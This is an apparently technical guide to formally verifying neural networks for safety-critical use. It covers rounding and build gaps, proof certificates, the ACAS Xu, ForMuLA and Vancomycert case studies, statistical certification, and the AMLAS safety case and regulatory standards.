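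In 2026 they replayed every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs ONNX files. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output came within 0.0001 of violating the specification without doing so, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported "holds". This is fair in a competition between tools, but for a release it is safer to treat a near miss as a failure, because the cars on the road may not all have identical hardware.

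If the search space is small enough to enumerate, as in the earlier brightness query, the team can run the enumeration on the released build. The result then applies directly to the released software, as long as the build always gives the same answer for the same picture. If the search space is infinite or too large to enumerate, the team can compare the scores from the ONNX file with those from the build on every test photograph, at several thicknesses of frost. This comparison takes little time and should reveal most conversion mistakes, although it can't prove that the two agree on every picture.

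### Proof certificates

A verifier can also write down its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be much simpler than the verifier, and people need to trust only the checker.

The two-unit network from the earlier hand calculation shows how this works. A counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities at once:

h₂ − h₁ ≤ 0.25 (the car's lead is zero or less)

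h₁ ≤ c (the limit on the first unit)

c + 1 − h₂ ≤ 0 (the value of the second unit)

Adding the left sides gives c + 1, and adding the right sides gives c + 0.25, so a counterexample would require 1 ≤ 0.25, which is impossible. In general, the inequalities may need different multipliers before they are added, and the certificate lists these multipliers. The checker confirms that each inequality follows from the network and the query. It then multiplies the inequalities, adds them, and checks that the result is a contradiction. When the verifier has split the problem into cases, the certificate needs a list of multipliers for each case, so a proof with a million cases has a very long certificate. The checker must also confirm that no case is missing.

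Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou can produce certificates for several common kinds of unit. Its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could in principle cause errors in the checker too. Other researchers wrote a checker in Imandra, a programming language that also supports proofs about programs. This checker calculates exactly but is slower. Certificates are not yet routine, and the organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

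Without a certificate, an error in the verifier can pass into an otherwise rigorous argument. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated controller that chooses doses of an antibiotic. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the drug never reaches a toxic concentration in their model, however many doses the controller gives. The proof relies on one property of the network. They verified this property with the verifier Marabou and stated it in Rocq as an axiom, which Rocq doesn't check, so Rocq would not detect an error in Marabou's result.

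A certificate confirms the verifier's reasoning about the exact network. It doesn't show that the car runs that network, so the implementation gap remains.

### Allowing for rounding

A team can strengthen the formula so that rounding can't overturn the result. If the build's score for each label differs from the exact score by at most e, the difference between two scores can change by at most 2e. The formula should therefore require an acceptable label to lead by more than 2e. If e is 0.001, a lead of 0.0021 is enough.

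It is harder to find a value of e that always holds. When a program adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, a standard limit on the error, whatever the order, is about:

(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the numbers' sizes, ignoring signs)

For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this is at most 999 × 0.00000006 × 1,000, or about 0.06. The actual error is usually far smaller, because many of the rounding errors cancel out. However, errors carry over from each layer to the next, so in a deep network the guaranteed limit can become larger than most leads. The stronger formula would then fail for pictures that the program labels correctly.

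The limit also applies only to plain addition. Some fast convolution methods calculate different intermediate values and need a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard say that some verifiers already allow for rounding in plain sums, but that nobody had studied how well this would work for the faster methods. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that proofs about deployed networks require much more computation than proofs about networks with exact arithmetic.

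An alternative that takes less work is to measure the largest difference between the file and the build on the team's test pictures and use ten times that value as e. This is reasonable for a network that the team trained itself, but it isn't a proof, and it wouldn't expose a network designed to misbehave in an environment that the team never tested.

### Verifying the integers and fixing the build

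Compressing the network to small integers can remove some of these problems. Unlike floating-point numbers, integers have the same sum in any order, provided that no total exceeds the largest value the format can hold. The team has to verify the network after compressing it, because a proof about the original may not hold for the compressed version, as the example with 0.52 and 0.48 shows. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that leading verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN represent numbers in a way that doesn't suit integers. The team would need other tools, based on integer programming or on SMT solvers that work with individual bits. It would also have to check that the compressed network is still accurate enough.

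If the program keeps floating-point numbers, the team can at least make its results repeatable by fixing the versions of all libraries, the compiler settings, the algorithm for each layer and the order of additions, and by installing the program on only one type of chip. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch lets engineers fix the choice of algorithm, but the standard software for running ONNX files doesn't.

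A single uncontrolled operation can change a network's trained weights. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), researchers trained a network 1,000 times with one operation whose additions could occur in any order, and got 1,000 different sets of weights. Making the finished network repeatable as well slowed it down on a graphics processor. In a car, that delay could break the requirement to recognise another vehicle within half a second, so the team has to repeat its timing test on the repeatable build.

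A fixed build still rounds numbers, so the proof still needs an allowance for rounding. But the counterexamples the team replays and the differences it measures now come from the program that every car will run. The team should also record a digital fingerprint of the verified file and of the build made from it, so anyone can later confirm which weights the proof covers and which program the team tested.

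## Three components followed from requirement to verdict

Researchers have taken real networks through the same steps as the invented frost formula. The networks in this section advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, estimate how long a bearing will last, and choose antibiotic doses.

### ACAS Xu and the intruder straight ahead

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, to choose one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5° a second and a strong one by 3°. An early version kept its advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Certified flight hardware has little memory, so the developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. Each network handles one combination of the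 previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine options).

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) defined and checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

The search space needs no test data, because each network has only five inputs and all of them are physical quantities.

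| Input | Range in the formula | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder, ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | About 460 to 550 metres |
| Direction of the intruder, θ | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within 3.4° of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, ψ | 3.10 to π radians | Within 2.4° of the opposite direction, on one side |
| Aircraft's speed, v₁ | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | About 1,080 to 1,320 km/h |
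| Intruder's speed, v₂ | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | About 1,050 to 1,320 km/h |

The definition of property 3 gives only lower limits for the two speeds. The upper limits used here are the highest speeds in the other properties.

The network gives each advisory a score, and the lowest score wins. The correctness condition is therefore that at least one of the four turns scores lower than "clear of conflict":

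for every ρ, θ, ψ, v₁ and v₂ in these ranges: min(weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) < clear of conflict

The network gives the advisory with the lowest score, so the verifier searches for an input where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. Someone who assumed the highest score wins would reverse the comparison. The resulting proof would show only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory, and the network could still give it.

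The verifier, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, for example by giving a ReLU unit an output that doesn't match its input, and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

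The table gives the results for all ten properties. The times are the totals for all the networks tested.

| Property | Holds | Violated | Undecided | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
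| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
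| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Property 3 held for all 42 networks tested, and checking each one took 11 minutes on average. The three networks left out cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory there.

The counterexample to property 8 was an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 did not lead to a plan for retraining. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. This explains why the violations occur but not why they are harmless, so a team preparing a release would also need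 to justify accepting them in terms of the hazard.

Verification is now much faster. The ten properties are a standard benchmark in the annual competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues reported that the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all of them within the same limit at VNN-COMP 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. That is at most six hours of computation, compared with about ten days in 2017, although today's hardware is faster too.

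The original study found only 36 counterexamples. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those that the original study left out of properties 2, 3 and 4. If the 2017 verdicts were correct, at most five of the 11 additional counterexamples can come from queries that were undecided then. At least six must come from networks to which the original properties did not apply, so those are not evidence of a fault.

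### What property 3 leaves open

Property 3 covers much less than its wording suggests. At the distances and speeds in the formula, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn in that time would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet. A useful warning has to come earlier, at distances the formula doesn't cover. The formula also leaves out slower aircraft.

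The range for ψ is also incomplete. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder whose heading is 1° past exactly opposite has a ψ of about −3.12, which is outside the range. The formulation is therefore unsound as a translation of the sentence about an intruder straight ahead, and is sound only for a claim that states the five ranges.

Within those ranges, the network may still advise a turn in the wrong direction, because any turn satisfies the condition. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that following the advisories avoids collisions. They also state that their verifier's safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee soundness.

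The verdict doesn't carry over to other networks that do the same job. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a check of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away, but it failed to turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

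### Safety Nets: agreement with the whole table

Because the ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table, they could also be required to always give the same advisory as the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, build this requirement into the system. They work with two simplified, open-source relatives of the aircraft systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbing and descending.

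The search space is a grid of inputs, one for each entry in the table. Each of the 40 horizontal networks has three inputs, with 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, which gives 53,792 grid points. Each of the nine vertical networks has 4,053,465. The formula is:

for every grid point s: advisory(s) = table(s)

The team checks each trained network by enumeration, running it on every grid point and storing the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. These exceptions form a small table, the "safety net". In operation, the software looks for the current input in this table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The combined system is therefore correct at all of the roughly 38.6 million grid points, however poor the networks are, though a worse network needs a larger table.

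The best designs had three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 units each and were correct on at least 97% of the data. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

However, the Safety Net's guarantee covers only isolated grid points across the whole table, while property 3 covers every value in a tiny region. If the 41 directions are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and only 0° lies within property 3's range, which extends 3.4° either side of it. The horizontal system also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, far below the speeds in property 3.

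Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that did cover the values between grid points. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check each one, and stored the table's entries for every box where they could not confirm agreement. To keep this manageable, they fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft that had already lost their vertical separation.

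It would be simpler to round every measurement to the nearest grid point, a technique Cofer lists for systems of low complexity. The software would then receive only inputs that the team had checked. But it would treat an intruder at 4° as if it were at 0°, so someone would have to show that the table's advice is still safe after rounding. Any mistakes in the table would also remain, because the requirement is only to reproduce the table.

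### ForMuLA: how long a bearing will last

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace published the results of their joint project ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, so that maintenance staff on the ground can plan their work. If the estimate is too high, a bearing may fail in service.

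Cofer, who works at Collins, lists three properties that the project checked:

- Stability: a small disturbance of the input does not greatly change the estimate.
- Robustness: the network still behaves acceptably near the limits of its operating conditions.
- Monotonicity: the estimate changes in only one direction as an input moves in one direction. For example, it should not rise as the signs of wear increase.

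Collins also supplied the networks to the verification competition. The competition's report uses "robustness" for what Cofer calls "stability", which concerns disturbances around a test point, so anyone comparing results has to check which property the term refers to in each source.

The input is a window of sensor readings from several successive moments. The three networks in the competition take 400 to 800 values and have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a script picks windows at random from a test dataset. For the disturbances, it varies 2 to 16 values by 5% to 40%, and for monotonicity, it uses shifts of 5% to 20%.

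With xᵢ for a recorded window and ε for the largest acceptable change in the estimate, the stability formula can take this form:

for every permitted variation x′ of xᵢ: | f(x′) − f(xᵢ) | ≤ ε

This is the "unchanged output" condition applied to a number instead of a label, so a wrong estimate, such as one that is far too high, can also satisfy it. Comparing f(x′) with the bearing's true remaining life would reveal the error.

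Checking monotonicity requires two copies of the network, because a query with one copy can compare each shifted window only with the original. Suppose the estimate is 100 flights for the original, 80 after a shift of 10% towards more wear and 90 after a shift of 20%. The one-copy query finds no violation because both shifted estimates are below 100, even though the estimate rises from 80 to 90 as wear increases. To rule out such a rise, the formula has to compare every pair of shifted windows.

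The competition also includes "if-then" properties, which set ranges for the inputs and an expected range for the output. These resemble the ACAS Xu properties, but independent ranges for hundreds of readings allow signals that jump between the limits at every reading. A counterexample with such a signal may be a false alarm, because no real bearing would produce it.

EASA's summary of the project concludes that formal methods, together with statistical techniques, can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The summary doesn't report what share of the test points the verifiers proved, so it supports using the method but not a claim about this estimator's reliability. It also lists the tools' scalability as a challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs.

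The choice of disturbances also limits what a proof can show. The disturbances change only 16 readings in a 400-reading window (4%) or two in an 800-reading window (0.25%), whereas electrical noise would affect every reading. A proof for one set of 16 readings doesn't cover another set, and there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 16 readings from 400. Letting every reading vary by a small amount would be more realistic but harder to verify.

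### Vancomycert: from one dose to any number of doses

Sirman and colleagues studied a controller that gives vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. A neural network verifier can check a single decision but can't track the drug's concentration over weeks. The team therefore used a verifier to prove a property of the network, then derived the requirement from that property in Rocq, much like the three-step decomposition described earlier.

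The search space again consists of five ranges. The concentration ranges from zero to the safe limit, body temperature from 36.5 to 40 °C, and white blood cell count from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. Patients are between 18 and 89 years old and weigh between 50 and 100 kg.

The correctness condition comes from a simple model that treats the body as a single volume V. The body absorbs the drug at a rate kₐ and eliminates it at a rate kₑ. After a dose, the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The height of the peak is proportional to the dose, so a dose D adds at most q·D, where q simplifies to:

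q = e^(−kₑ·t*) / V, with the peak at time t* = ln(kₐ / kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

With c for the current concentration, L for the safe limit and f for the dose that the network chooses, the formula is:

for every combination of inputs in the five ranges: c + q · f ≤ L

For example, with invented values of 0.1 per hour for kₑ and 0.2 per hour for kₐ, the peak comes after about seven hours and e^(−kₑ·t*) is 0.5. With a volume of 50 litres, q is 0.01, so a dose of 1,000 mg adds at most 10 mg per litre. If the limit is 20 mg per litre and the patient is already at 15 mg per litre, the network may give at most 500 mg.

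Rocq extends this to any number of doses by induction:

1. For the first dose, the formula keeps the concentration below the limit.
2. When the next dose is due, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, provided that the time between doses is at least t*. What remains of them can only decrease.
3. The network measures this remainder, c, and chooses a new dose that adds at most L − c. The total therefore stays below the limit until the dose after that, when the same argument applies again.

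The specification language Vehicle translates one specification for both Rocq and the verifier Marabou. The network has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 units. The team trained it on data from 50 simulated patients over 24 days, with a decision every 12 hours.

The team had to adjust the formula because Marabou can't handle strict inequalities. To prove "≤", it would have to search for a total greater than L. The team therefore changed the condition to "<", which only requires searching for a total of at least L. But if the concentration is already exactly L, "<" would require a negative dose. For the top 1% of the range, the formula instead requires a dose below a tiny amount ε, which the proof treats as zero. The software that delivers the drug would have to treat it as zero too.

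Sirman and colleagues present the result as a network that has the required property, and they name several limitations. Vehicle produces no proof certificate, so the Rocq proof has to assume that Marabou's result and Vehicle's translation are correct. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A controller that hardly ever gave the drug would satisfy the formula but leave the infection untreated.

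The proof also depends on the values of kₐ, kₑ and V, which the team must supply for each patient before verification. In the invented example, if the true volume is 40 litres instead of 50, the permitted dose of 500 mg adds 6.25 mg per litre, and the total can reach 21.25 mg per litre. More detailed models of vancomycin exist, but the team chose a simple one that it could verify.

The main theorem has a further gap. It adds up the concentrations from the doses the controller gives but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start. In the example, the patient starts with 15 mg per litre and receives 500 mg. Twelve hours later, the first dose contributes about 4.2 mg per litre and the original drug about 4.5. The theorem includes only the 4.2, so it allows a second dose that adds up to 15.8. The true concentration could then reach about 20.6, which is above the limit.

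A controller that measures the real concentration would read 8.7 and choose a smaller dose, so the network's property is still useful. Including the original drug in the total repairs the theorem. The induction then works as before, as long as that drug is only leaving the body.

### Physical quantities and recorded signals

Engineers can write down sensible limits for a distance, a temperature or an age, so neither ACAS Xu nor Vancomycert needed test data to define the search space. The ranges can still be narrow. Property 7 of ACAS Xu covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, while property 3 covers only about one forty-millionth of that space by volume.

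In Vancomycert, the proof about the whole system determines the concentration range. The formula has to cover every value from zero to the limit, because the concentration could be at any of them when a later dose is due, and any gap would invalidate the induction. Property 3 was not part of a comparable proof, so nothing required it to cover slower aircraft or greater distances. If a team can write its ranges directly, it should derive them from an argument about the whole system wherever possible.

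As with camera images, nobody can specify ranges that separate the bearing estimator's realistic inputs from impossible ones. The team has to start from recorded data instead, so the guarantee is narrower.

Even for a network with five inputs, the size of the region where a verifier can prove that the advisory stays the same depends on the starting point. Katz and colleagues tested regions around five arbitrary input points for one ACAS Xu network. Around one point, the advisory stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1 in every input, the largest change they tried. Around another, they proved this for changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05. They expect each point to need its own limit, so proofs around some recordings are a poor guide to the regions around others.

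Cofer considers networks feasible for the most critical aviation uses only if they are small and have a few well-defined numerical inputs, which rules out images. He also notes that functions this simple can often be implemented without machine learning, and that engineers choose a network to save memory or computing time. This was the case for ACAS Xu, where the lookup table came before the network. Machine learning is most useful for perception, but perception is also the hardest to verify, and there is no table of correct answers for camera images.

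## Using the result in the release decision

Suppose the verifier finishes the 1,200 queries of the corrected frost formula and returns "holds" for 1,150, a counterexample for 12 and "unknown" for 38. The formula covers all 1,200 photographs, so the counterexamples make it false. But hardly any camera component would be released if a single counterexample always blocked a release, so the team has to decide how many failures it can accept, and of what kind.

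### Turning verdicts into pass or fail

The team should write down this pass criterion before it sees any results. Afterwards, it will be tempted to lower the frost limit uᵢ for the 12 failing photographs until the counterexamples disappear. The new proofs would be correct, but they would leave out some frost that people can see through, and the requirement covers all such frost. The acceptable number of failures has to come from the hazard, as in the calculation for stopped vehicles. A figure without that link can easily enter a safety case, as happened with SMIRK's 93%, which came from an example in a guidance document.

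An "unknown" should count as a failure until someone resolves it. If the team drops the 38 undecided photographs, the share with a proof rises from 95.8% to 99.0%, although the component hasn't changed. Dropping them also tends to remove the hardest cases, because verifiers often return "unknown" where the correct label has only a small lead. The team can resolve an "unknown" by allowing more time, splitting the range of frost, trying another sound verifier or, if the search space is small enough, enumerating it. An attack that finds no failure leaves the photograph undecided.

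Someone other than the developers should review the counterexamples. Each one is a single value of c, so the reviewers also need to know how far the failure extends. If a photograph fails at a frost of 0.3, further queries might prove that the component passes at every value below 0.29 and above 0.31, or they might show that it fails from 0.2 upwards. If the reviewers find that a counterexample is a false alarm, the team corrects the formula and reruns it for every photograph, instead of just deleting the counterexample. If the failure is genuine, the team repairs the component or explains, in terms of the hazard, why the system can tolerate it.

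The decision also needs a record that ties the proof to one build, so that someone can still tell a year later whether the proof applies to the software in a particular car. Besides the fingerprints of the verified file and the build, the record should identify the test photographs, the program that draws the frost, the limits uᵢ, and the verifier's version and settings. It should also list every verdict and review decision.

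### The AMLAS verification argument

A safety case has to connect these results to the requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role in the system to deploying it. Each stage has a template for the safety case, which the team fills in with its own claims and evidence.

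In the verification stage, the top claim is that the component satisfies one particular safety requirement. Formal verification and testing are parallel branches below it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the template. The table lists its claims with evidence the team could supply for the frost formula.

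| Branch | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The formal property represents the intent of the requirement | The phrase-by-phrase tracing, and the human experiment behind the limits uᵢ |
| Formal | The property holds for the learned model | The verifier's results, with each unresolved "unknown" counted as a failure |
| Formal | The formal model represents the learned model and its operating environment | A comparison of the verified file with the build, and of drawn frost with real frost |
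| Testing | The component meets the requirement on the test data | Results on new photographs, including some taken through real frost |
| Testing | The test data are sufficient for the requirement | A list of the conditions that the photographs cover |
| Testing | The test platform represents the operational platform | Tests of the released build on the car's own hardware |
| Both | Verification was independent of development | A log showing that the developers had no access to the test photographs |

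Hawkins and colleagues require a written justification for the claim about the requirement's intent. A proof about pixel values is rarely enough. They point out that someone who knows a network is robust to pixel changes below 0.06 still knows little about how it will perform in rain.

Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. In their illustrative graph, the detector's average score falls below the requirement once the fog level exceeds 0.5. They argue that this is acceptable if normal operation never involves more fog than that. To use the argument, a team has to translate 0.5 into something a driver or a weather station can measure, such as visibility in metres. It also has to distinguish an average score from a proof about every sign, because the average can meet the requirement while the detector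 misses some signs completely.

In the template, Hawkins and colleagues say that a team must show that the formal model represents the learned model and its environment, and that the test platform represents the operational one, but they don't develop an argument for either claim. The first claim covers both the implementation gap and the difference between real frost and the program's frost. It is better to argue these two separately, because the build can match the file perfectly even if the program's frost differs from real frost.

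The guidance also doesn't specify what to do when a verifier returns "unknown". For inconclusive tests, it suggests collecting more data. In one example, a network that predicts stopping distances behaves safely at all but three of the evenly spaced test values, and the testers gather more data around those three. A verifier could help by checking the intervals between the test values, where the network might also fail.

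The template allows a team to use either branch alone if it justifies the choice. For a camera, the formal branch alone would provide no evidence for any scene outside the 1,200 regions.

### From test items to the road

Extending the claim to other scenes requires statistics, and the 1,200 photographs are unsuitable for this because the team chose them deliberately and added night scenes until the formula covered the requirement. Paterson and colleagues recommend choosing verification data this way, with more than the usual share of difficult cases. But such a sample doesn't show how often failures occur in ordinary driving. Estimating that rate requires a second set of scenes, drawn at random from the operating conditions.

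*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the quantity to estimate as the total probability, in operation, of all the inputs that the component gets wrong. With proofs, the team can estimate a stricter quantity, the share of scenes that have a failure anywhere in their region.

Suppose the team draws 3,000 independent scenes and the verifier proves the formula for all of them. As in the earlier calculation for 3,000 random values of c, the team can then claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of scenes have a failure. If three scenes fail, the limit rises to about 0.26%, the share at which only 5% of such samples would contain three or fewer failures.

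Ordinary tests on 3,000 photographs would give the same percentages, but each test covers just one picture of a scene. With a proof, a scene passes only if the component is right at every permitted thickness of frost.

The same calculation helps the team set its pass criterion. If the hazard analysis sets the tolerable share of failures at 0.2% of scenes, the team can accept at most one failure in 3,000 scenes, because two would raise the limit to 0.21%. A component with a true share of 0.05%, a quarter of the tolerable share, would still fail this test about 44% of the time. With 12,000 scenes, the team could accept up to 15 failures, and the same component would almost certainly pass.

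Treating an "unknown" as a failure also has a large effect here. If 2,960 scenes have a proof and 40 remain undecided, the limit is about 1.7% when the 40 count as failures and 0.1% when they are left out.

The inference assumes that the scenes are independent. If the 3,000 pictures are frames from 30 drives, 100 from each, many will show the same car in the same light. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to only 30 independent observations, and 30 passes can only establish a limit of about 9.5%.

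Reusing the scenes after retraining also makes the test result unreliable. A team that trains its next version on the failures may fix only those scenes and not similar ones, so a perfect score on the next test is no evidence about the rest. Even without such training, testing more versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. If every version truly fails on 0.1% of scenes, each has a 5% chance of passing on 3,000 scenes. If 20 versions had independent chances, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

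Changed operating conditions have a similar effect. Suppose the component fails in 0.1% of summer scenes and 5% of winter scenes, and the team sampled only in summer. If winter scenes later make up a fifth of the total, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, more than ten times the rate measured in summer.

Finally, the percentage applies only to failures inside the regions. For a new scene, the region consists of a clear picture plus the frost that the program draws. Mud on the lens and real frost that looks different from the drawn frost are outside this region, so the component could fail on both without affecting the 0.1%.

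Even a valid limit of 0.1% is fairly loose for a safety-critical function. With a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as in the earlier example, it would allow one scene with a possible failure every 500 kilometres. The braking software and other sensors would have to handle those cases, or the team would need far more scenes to show a lower limit. Showing that fewer than one scene in a million has a possible failure takes about three million scenes without a failure.

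### A certificate based on sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using statistics within each region as well. In their framework, a regulator or other authority first fixes an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs that the certificate will cover, so the developer can't adjust the criterion after seeing the results. The developer then estimates an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that limit is no higher than the acceptable probability.

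The measurement uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one picture and records the highest score that any wrong label receives on each copy. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates from the curve how often a wrong label would score high enough to count as a failure. gRoMA averages the results over randomly chosen pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

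This requires no access to the network's internals, so an outside assessor can test a commercial product. Levy and Perl also cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, in which RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

The weak point is the curve, which can give a probability even to a failure that never occurred in the sample. That probability is reliable only if the curve is accurate far from the sampled values. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures and falsely certify an unsafe system. If the scores don't follow a normal curve, the developer has to narrow the range of inputs or enumerate every input in it.

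Their worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours, divided among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They call it a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. The target would be hard to reach. Under the inequality they use for the sampling margin, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ independent pictures. A simpler test that only counts passes and failures would still need about 4.6 billion pictures without a failure.

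The developer also has to convert units, because the limit is per hour and the tools measure failures per altered picture. At ten pictures a second, the network processes 36,000 an hour. If misclassifying any one picture could cause a failure, the limit per picture would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. gRoMA also examines only pictures that the network classifies correctly before alteration, so the developer has to add the error rate on unaltered pictures separately.

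Like the calculation for 3,000 proved scenes, the certificate depends on a representative sample and doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range. Within each region, however, a proof covers every value, while RoMA estimates a probability. RoMA is therefore more useful for networks that are too large or too secret for a verifier.

### What standards and regulators ask for

None of the main standards and guidance documents requires a formal proof for a component that uses machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that standards gave high-level principles and left the concrete methods open to interpretation, and this is still largely true.

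| Document | Status in October 2026 | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks | International standard from 2023 | Describes how to use formal methods, but doesn't oblige a developer to use them |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification from 2024 | Acceptable as evidence in the safety argument, not required |
| UL 4600, on autonomous products | Standard, first edition in 2020 | Acceptable as evidence in the safety case, not required |
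| EASA's concept paper on machine learning | Issue 02 from March 2024; Issue 03 is a proposal | Acceptable for some objectives, not required |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07, on trustworthy AI | Proposal from November 2025 | No binding effect yet |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, on machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft | No final text yet |

EASA has come closest to endorsing proof. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help meet key certification objectives from Issue 02. A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof as evidence but can also use other methods. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists evidence such as robustness testing, representative data, performance monitoring and control of software versions, but doesn't mention formal proof.

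The concept papers are guidance, but EASA reports that certification projects already apply them through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that existing rules don't cover adequately. The UK CAA's *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* identifies such a gap in the specifications for small aeroplanes.

EASA is preparing more formal rules. NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Issue 03 of the concept paper extends the guidance to advanced automation and other AI techniques, and EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

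ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American designations of one joint standard, whose target date has slipped repeatedly. An older page from EUROCAE, the European partner, gave December 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in June 2027. A team that needs approval before then should agree on its evidence directly with the regulator.

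The AI Act leaves a similar choice open. Levy and Perl note that its articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness require technical documentation for high-risk systems but don't specify the form of the evidence.

Regulators may also ask why anyone should trust the verifier. Under EASA's rule for AI-based tools, a tool needs qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose) if people rely on its output without full, independent verification, but may not need it otherwise. The same reasoning would favour a verifier that produces proof certificates, because a separate program can check them.

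Finally, a proof about the trained network covers only part of the development process. An EASA report describes a W-shaped process in which engineers verify the learning process, implement the model, and then verify the version that runs in the product.

### Proof or testing as the main evidence

Bensalem and colleagues argue for relying mainly on statistics and monitoring. They say that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice because developers can't know everything the environment will contain. They also think a perfect network is unlikely to exist for any real-world task, since failures are so easy to find.

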